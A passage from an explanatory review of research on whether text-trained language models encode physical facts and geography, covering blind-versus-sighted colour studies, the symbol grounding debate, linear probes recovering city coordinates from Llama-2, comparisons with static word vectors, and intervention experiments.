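This reporting bias directly affects physical properties, but it may distort word vectors less than the raw counts suggest. Suppose that "white" occurs with "elephant" 30 times and "grey" 10 times, and that "white" is five times as common as "grey" in the whole corpus. The raw counts associate elephants more strongly with white. PMI divides by the frequency of each colour word, giving 30/5 = 6 for white and 10/1 = 10 for grey, so the association with grey is stronger. Whether this happens for most animals depends on the actual word frequencies, which Ostarek and colleagues did not correct for.

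In a later study, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people described objects and acted them out with gestures. They shared much of their knowledge but again differed most on animals. Another later study, *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, reports that the two groups disagreed more about how similar two birds or mammals are than about how similar two kinds of place are, such as a swamp and a bay. Animals may therefore be an unfavourable test of what language conveys about the physical world.

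In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects is likely to have. Individual blind participants' answers correlated on average at .59 with the average answers of a sighted group, compared with .72 for individual sighted participants. Blind and sighted people both gave more colours to objects that benefit from them, such as a book of fairy tales, than to objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. When asked why, one blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention. This is the same kind of inference as from bird to feathers, except that it starts from an object's purpose.

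GPT-4's answers correlated with those of both groups at about .5. Hauptman and colleagues note that recent models also correctly give the typical colours of animals, including brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. They cite work by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan in which smaller models repeated the bias in text and called bananas green. The failure on colour therefore seems to depend partly on model size, and a large enough body of text contains the facts.

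### Language models with and without images

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used rating scales to make a broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They gave four language models the same instructions that people had received in two large surveys, covering about 4,442 words. Seven scales were about matters such as emotion and how easily a word brings an image to mind. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body.

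For each scale, Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Emotion, imagery and similar (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
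| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual scales and some related ones, such as touch, which suggests that images supply something text lacks. But GPT-4 and Gemini are also newer than the text-only models from the same companies, and training on images did not bring Gemini to the human level on any of the senses. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 counts as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that learned from images. If Xu and colleagues are right, the result on colours does not show what text alone can provide.

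The scales do not measure knowledge of physical facts. A person can know that an elephant weighs several tonnes without having touched one, and a model can give the right weight but misjudge how much people experience elephants through touch. Xu and colleagues grouped "semantic size", or how big a word's meaning seems, with emotion and imagery. GPT-4 reached the human level on all seven scales in that group, so its weaknesses on the senses and actions do not extend to this measure of size.

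All four models are old, but later work has not settled the matter. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 language models list properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in two earlier experiments. It found a large, consistent gap between people and models in how they ground these concepts in experience, such as perception and emotion. The paper also cites studies in which models approximated human ratings of emotional and sensory qualities, so the size of the gap may depend on the task. Qiu (2025), by contrast, reports that language models' internal representations match both human judgements and patterns of brain activity, and concludes that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. A model could match people in how it organises concepts overall and still differ from them on smell or movement.

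### The dispute over grounding

Some philosophers and linguists think no amount of such evidence would show that a program trained on text understands what the words mean. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad argued that at least some symbols must get their meaning from perception, and that others can then get theirs from those symbols.

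Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When one of the people faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the link between words and what a speaker wants to convey.

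Max Louwerse, who made the newspaper maps with Rolf Zwaan, takes a position between these views and the idea that text is enough. He calls it symbol interdependency: words depend for their meaning partly on perception and partly on each other. People talk about the world they perceive, so language has come to reflect much of that world's structure. People can often rely on the relations between words, and they use their experience when those relations are not enough.

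The city maps fit this view well, since three known cities are enough to orient the rough arrangement derived from newspaper text, and two animals of known weight are enough to convert a size score into kilograms. A small amount of outside information can therefore connect a large structure learned from text to the physical world. This is compatible with Harnad's argument, which requires only some symbols to connect directly to the world, but it counts against the stronger idea that people have to learn each physical fact through their own senses.

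The studies of blind people support symbol interdependency more than learning from text alone. Blind people have handled large and small things, so they can connect "larger than a cow" to a size they have felt. They have no such experience of colour. For this reason, John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this explanation for their result on colour. However, it can't be the full explanation, since blind people judge which colours are alike much as sighted people do, and can estimate how colourful an object is from its purpose.

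Lucy and Gauthier's results and those of Xu and colleagues give some support to the claim that text lacks perceptual information. More text or a better model might supply that information, as seems to have happened with the colours of animals. Harnad, Bender and Koller raise a separate objection, which would apply even to a program that gave the size and colour of every animal correctly, because its answers could still depend only on relations between words. An accurate map or size ranking therefore cannot refute them, though it does show that those relations match the physical world more closely than the dictionary example might suggest.

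## What a decoded position shows about a model

When a linear probe predicts a city's coordinates from a language model's internal vectors, the model may contain something like a map, or it may only associate each city with words typical of its region. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) concluded that the evidence favours the view that language models learn coherent representations of the real world rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

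### The case for a map

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names and coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings, plus 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They gave each name to models from Llama 2, a family that Meta released in 2023. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector. They took the vector for the last token of each name and fitted a ridge probe, the same kind of penalised linear map that works on static vectors, to predict the place's coordinates. The table shows R² on held-out places, using vectors from 60% of the way through the layers. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

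| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | .88 | .80 | .22 |
| Llama-2-13B | .90 | .83 | .24 |
| Llama-2-70B | .91 | .86 | .36 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was much lower for Pythia, a family of smaller open models, possibly because they were trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² by at most .02 for the world and the United States, and lowered it for New York. The linear probe, which is a weighted sum, therefore recovered nearly all the location information that the network could find.

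Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy, so the vectors seem to contain the location whether or not the model is asked for it. Probes also generalized from one type of place to another. Gurnee and Tegmark measured this with the proximity error, which is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true position than that place's own prediction is. Random guessing gives .5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose only from .11 to .15 when the probe was tested on a type of place left out of its training data, such as natural landmarks.

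Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own results. A model might have a separate feature for each country, meaning a direction in which a place's vector points if the place is in that country. A latitude probe could then weight the France feature at 46 and the Kenya feature at about 0, and put every place in the middle of its country. In that case, the model would represent only which country each place is in, and the map would come from the coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe.

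Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe relied only on country features by leaving out one country at a time. Such a probe would have no weight for the missing country, so it should place that country's cities more or less at random. For Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rose from .07 to .16, still far below the .5 expected from random placement. The probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the average of the other places, but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe converts into degrees. They add that features for larger or smaller regions could produce the same result, since a probe that uses a feature for West Africa would place an unfamiliar West African country in roughly the right location.

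Their most direct evidence comes from individual neurons, the units in each layer that calculate a weighted sum and pass on the result. They found neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and some of these tracked location fairly well on their own. The researchers had not trained these neurons on coordinates, so the model had learned to calculate something close to what the probe calculates. When they set one such neuron to zero in Llama-2-7B, the model's predictions worsened most in passages about climate, such as one where the next token was a code for a type of tropical climate. With another neuron set to zero, the model was worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These examples show that the neurons affect the output, but they are about as consistent with neurons that respond to a kind of region as with neurons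 that track a coordinate.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps as basic ingredients of a world model, not a complete one. Some philosophers have gone further. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says the maps' clear layout suggests that the representations "go beyond mere statistical associations".

### Objections from earlier work

Two years earlier, Liétard and colleagues had reached a more cautious conclusion. They probed word2vec and the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and measured how much lower each probe's error was than its error with shuffled coordinates. With linear probes on cities, the error was 56% lower for the larger version of BERT, 50% lower for word2vec and 36% lower for GPT-2. With small neural networks as probes, word2vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. The average errors were mostly between 2,500 and 5,000 km, good enough to find the right continent but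 not much more. Probes also correctly classified whether two countries share a border about 81% to 87% of the time, and the accuracy for word2vec, 85%, was about the same as for the language models.

Liétard and colleagues called the geographic knowledge in language models limited, but noted that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to model size, since the largest model had only 345 million parameters. Llama-2-70B has about 200 times as many, and its results suggest they are right. They were less fair to earlier work on static vectors, saying that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Gupta and colleagues had used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of .88 for distances. More importantly, Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static vectors on their own list of places, so they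 could not tell how much of the accuracy required a language model.

Ruder soon wrote in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* that the earlier maps make the result unsurprising, and that models do not have to be large to encode location. Marcus argued in *muddles about models* that a correlation between where cities are and what people say about them is not a map, and that no sensible person would put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, as the probe had done. Such errors could come from the probe rather than the model, since probes on static vectors can also place cities with ambiguous names in the ocean.

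A later demonstration, *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), had the same gap. Its author, jacob_drori, fitted probes that predicted three coordinates for each landmark and plotted the results as a globe. Konkol and colleagues had already predicted the same kind of coordinates from static vectors. A commenter on the post suggested that very simple models would give something similar, because the names of nearby places are statistically associated.

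### The same places with static vectors

Barenholtz made the missing comparison with the same list of places, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe. Probes trained on the average of the static vectors for the words in each name reached an R² of .50 with GloVe, .56 with word2vec and .59 with fastText, compared with .88 for Llama-2-7B. Static vectors therefore account for at least half of the variance in the places' coordinates, but the language model accounts for much more.

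One possible reason for the improvement is that a language model joins the pieces of a name better than simple averaging does. Most of the improvement comes from the layers that process the input vectors, rather than from the input vectors themselves. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's input vectors over all the tokens in a name, R² was only .53 for latitude and .60 for longitude, about the same as for the static vectors.

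Another reason is that a language model may be better at working out which place a name refers to. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles remove that difficulty, and they reach .79 for both latitude and longitude. On the same places, Pythia-2.8B reaches .77 and .81, and Llama-2-7B reaches .89 and .90. Fixed associations can therefore match the smaller language model once the place is known. Barenholtz presents this as proof that such associations can be enough, but not as a fair comparison. The article vectors have the right place built in, and they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the list of places.

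The match also holds only for R². The median distance between the predicted and true positions was 1,192 km for Pythia and 758 km for Llama, but 2,448 km for the article vectors. Pythia probably gets most places nearly right but a minority badly wrong, which lowers its R². The article vectors avoid many of the worst mistakes but place most cities less precisely.

### How much comes from knowing the country

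A much simpler method, which uses no vectors, beats the R² of .88. Barenholtz gave each held-out place the average position of the training places in its country. This scored .96 for latitude and .97 for longitude, because most countries are small compared with the distances between countries. A high score on a world map therefore requires little more than sorting places into the right countries.

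To measure how well the predictions place cities within a country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions, then calculated the correlation. Someone who knew only the country would score 0. The table shows the results, along with the same measure for continents. The last two columns are for latitude only.

| Source of the prediction | R², latitude | R², longitude | r within continents | r within countries |
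|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .47 | .53 | .33 | .06 |
| Word2vec | .54 | .57 | .39 | .08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | .76 | .79 | .64 | .20 |
| Llama-2-7B | .88 | .88 | .80 | .35 |
| True country only | .96 | .97 | .92 | 0 |

Within countries, Llama's predictions account for about 12% of the variance in latitude, and GloVe's for less than 1%. For longitude, the correlations are .23 for Llama and .05 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for its country, which removed all differences within countries, R² rose from .88 to .93 for latitude and .94 for longitude. Llama therefore does better than GloVe on this test mostly because it puts more places in the right country.

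However, the vectors contain more information about location within countries than these low correlations suggest. Fitting a probe to the whole world produces weights that separate countries, since nearly all the variance lies between them. Barenholtz also removed everything in the internal vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, and fitted new probes to what was left. The correlations within countries rose to .55 for latitude and .53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and to .47 and .49 in Pythia-2.8B.

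The averaged static vectors share part of this order within countries, but Llama retains a good deal that a linear map cannot recover from them. When Barenholtz removed whatever the static vectors could predict, Llama's correlations fell to .46 and .39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions left them at .54 and .52.

The results for the United States also suggest that Llama encodes location in more detail. Every place on that list is in the same country, so country features cannot distinguish them, yet Llama's R² was between .80 and .86. State features could explain much of this, just as country features could for the world. The list also includes zip codes, which are easier to locate because their first digit runs from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the Pacific coast. Barenholtz did not test static vectors on the American list, so it is unclear how much better the language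 model would do there.

### Whole continents left out

If an embedding identifies a new town as French, a probe can use that to locate the town without a map. Barenholtz therefore fitted probes on four continents and tested them on a fifth, repeated this for each continent, and calculated R² over all the predictions together.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −.52 | −.89 |
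| Word2vec | −.40 | −.94 |
| Wikipedia articles | −.03 | −.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −.31 | −.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −.22 | −.64 |

Every score is below zero. For places in the Americas, Llama's median error in longitude was 152 degrees, slightly worse than GloVe's 142.

A negative score here means that the probe failed to extend to a new continent, not necessarily that it did worse than a probe with no information. Suppose there were two equally large continents, one centred on longitude −90 and the other on 90. A probe that learned nothing would predict the average longitude of the continent it was trained on, so on the other continent it would be wrong by 180 degrees each time and score about −3.

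The failure is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that the model has one direction running steadily from west to east around the world. A probe that found such a direction on four continents would also have worked on the fifth. The failure does not rule out every kind of map. In the wave theory of embeddings, for example, a coordinate is a sum of many waves, and weights that rebuild it on one part of the map may not work elsewhere. The probe could also have missed a true west–east direction because other features predicted longitude well enough on the continents it was fitted on.

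The countries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out usually had neighbours in the training data. This made the problem easier and may be why the probes still found the right direction.

### Which words follow longitude

A probe could be using something other than a map. Barenholtz tested about 16,000 common words, excluding country names and other geographic terms. He measured how similar each word's GloVe vector was to the vectors of place names, and how closely this similarity followed the places' coordinates.

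The words closest to eastern places included British spellings such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". Text about India, Australia and much of Europe, which all lie east of the Americas, often uses these spellings. The words closest to western places included "ucla", "purdue" and "baylor", which are American universities, and "anaheim", a city in California. The southern words included "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue". The northern words, which included "theorem", "transcript" and "xerox", were harder to explain.

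The strongest correlations were about .45, although none of these words states a coordinate. Some may be on the list by chance, because they are the most extreme of thousands of candidates. Still, a probe could get much of longitude right from cues such as British spelling, which separates large groups of countries, without any information about distance. British spelling would not help the probe tell whether Lyon is east of Bordeaux.

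No small group of words accounts for most of the location information. When Barenholtz removed the directions in the GloVe vectors associated with country names, R² for latitude fell by .095, compared with .032 for random words of similar frequency. Removing the directions associated with compass words lowered R² no more than removing those for random words. The latent-variable account of co-occurrence would predict that the information is spread over much of the vocabulary in this way.

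Dates follow the same pattern. Predictions of the year a historical figure died reached an R² of .80 from static vectors for Wikipedia articles and .82 from Llama-2-7B. Knowing only the century gives an R² of almost exactly 1, and none of the vectors ordered people very well within a century.

### Control tasks

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score might come from what the probe has learned and not from what the vectors contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The vectors cannot contain information about labels that the researchers have just made up, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined

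selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested it on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using vectors from ELMo. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real task is slightly higher, but it says less about the vectors because the network can memorise almost anything.

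The design of control tasks is open to dispute. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same label. The control task may therefore be easier than the real one for reasons unrelated to the probe.

For locations, the equivalent control task shuffles the coordinates among the cities, as in the tests by Liétard and colleagues. Memorising is less of a worry here, because every held-out place is new to the probe. But a control task cannot detect the problem that Barenholtz raised, which is that a probe may rely on associations with British spelling or with the name of a country. Those associations are real information in the vectors, so a probe that uses them will easily beat one fitted to shuffled coordinates. To find out whether a language model has more than these associations,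 researchers have to compare it with simpler vectors on the same places.

### Whether the model uses the position

A language model's internal vectors might contain a city's location even if the model never uses it. A probe could still find the location, because its only input is the vectors, not what later layers do with them.

Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that vectors don't represent geography merely because their structure resembles it. Almost anything resembles something else in its structure, so the system must also use the resemblance in a way that explains its success at some task. Rats, for example, have place cells, each most active in a particular location. The connections between these cells match the layout of the surroundings, and a rat may use them to plan the shortest route to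 a goal.

Williams also describes the possibility that the vectors match a pattern in language, which in turn matches the world, and that the match with language, rather than the match with the world, might explain the model's success. This is close to the explanation in terms of word associations. Williams still regards it as an open empirical question whether models trained only on text can represent the world.

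To find out whether a model uses a location, researchers can alter it inside the model and see whether the answers change. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did this while asking the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo which country a city is in. They changed the city's internal vector in small steps so that a probe's prediction moved towards the true coordinates or away from them. The model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points when the prediction moved towards the true coordinates, but fell by about 50 points, to nearly zero, when it moved away.

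A related test used a classifier trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's final layer. Editing the vector for Tokyo to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for South American countries and lowered those for Asian countries, but not by enough to change its answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models learn and use an internal model of space. Their results show that the directions found by the probe affect the answer, but not that these directions form a map. Country features would be well suited to naming a city's country, and a coordinate probe relies heavily on such features. Part of the drop to nearly zero may also come from general disruption of the model, because moving 80 steps from the true position could produce a vector unlike any the model normally handles. In the classifier test, they compared their edits with random changes,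 which had no effect, but they reported no such comparison for the model's own answers.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B for birth years, populations, coordinates and other quantities, and looked for directions in the model that predicted its answers. They then moved a vector along one of these directions and asked again. Without an edit, the model correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. With increasingly large edits, it gave 1929, 1957 and 1968.

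The rank correlation between the size of the edit and the answer was .84 for birth year but only .55 for longitude. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at the date line, which may partly explain the weaker result. The edits also substantially changed answers about other properties, with an average correlation of .58, so some of the directions may represent large and small numbers in general.

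These results show that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to what a model uses. Probes predicted longitude well (R² of at least .79) and elevation poorly (.43), yet edits changed the stated elevation much more reliably than the stated longitude, with a correlation of .88. A better test of whether a model uses a map would rely on questions that can't be answered from the country alone. For example, researchers could move the vector for Lyon south and ask the model whether Lyon or Marseille is further north. Heinzerling and Inui similarly leave open whether a model's comparisons of two people's birth years depend on where they lie along the birth-year direction.

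### Richer associations or another kind of structure

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Language models' advantage over static vectors could come from richer associations. They learn from far more text and can combine the parts of a name, so they should be better at identifying a place and its country. This explanation fits the findings that most of the advantage disappears when static vectors have the right identity built in, and that all the vectors fail on new continents.

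The advantage could instead reflect a different kind of structure. This would fit Llama's much smaller typical errors, the order within countries that static vectors lack, and the neurons that resemble a coordinate probe. None of this evidence is decisive, because better associations could also make predictions more precise and help order towns by province or state.

Co-occurrence statistics can themselves contain a map, so the contrast between statistics and a map is also less sharp than the debate suggests. A model with a usable map would be distinctive because it could store one position for each place and use it to answer many different questions, including questions about places that never appear together in any text.

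Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on geometric problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to the problems, never coordinates. A network trained on seven such tasks developed an arrangement of the cities that resembled a world map even without a probe.

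Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the network learned about them through the distance task, it could use them only for distances, but much of what it learned through the angle task carried over to the other tasks. Networks of this type can therefore build a map from relations alone, but even a network with a clear map may not add a new city to it in a form that other tasks can use.

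### Newer models

The largest model Barenholtz compared with static vectors is Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model far weaker than the language models of late 2026. Barenholtz notes that larger models may contain more than coarse sorting, or generalize better to unfamiliar continents, and says researchers should compare them with the same static vectors.

Some tests of newer models use the models' answers instead of their internal vectors. In *how does a blind model see the earth*, a blogger called henry laid a grid of coordinates over the world, asked models whether each point was on land or water, and plotted the answers. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled every point as land. In the map from a model three times as large, vague outlines began to appear. Willison (2025), in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, names the map from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of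 the better ones. Few texts state whether an arbitrary pair of coordinates is on land, so a good map must involve some generalisation from known places. But the test starts from coordinates, so it does not show that a model assigns a position to a city whenever the city's name appears in a text.

Newer models can also reason about relations without a map. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, on short prompts that stated two relations, such as who is whose daughter. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out the unstated relation. The researchers swapped parts of the internal vectors between prompts and found that the models mostly stored each stated relation as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it, instead of placing everyone in a single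 coordinate system. The prompts stated new facts, so the models may store the locations of well-known cities differently.

After ordinary training, a model's internal vectors may contain little spatial order at the scale of a single city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemma families with explicit information about locations, and found that probes then recovered coordinates more accurately. Grouping the internal vectors of the versions without this information produced clusters scattered almost randomly across Los Angeles. Llama-2-70B's low R² for New York also suggests little spatial order within a city.
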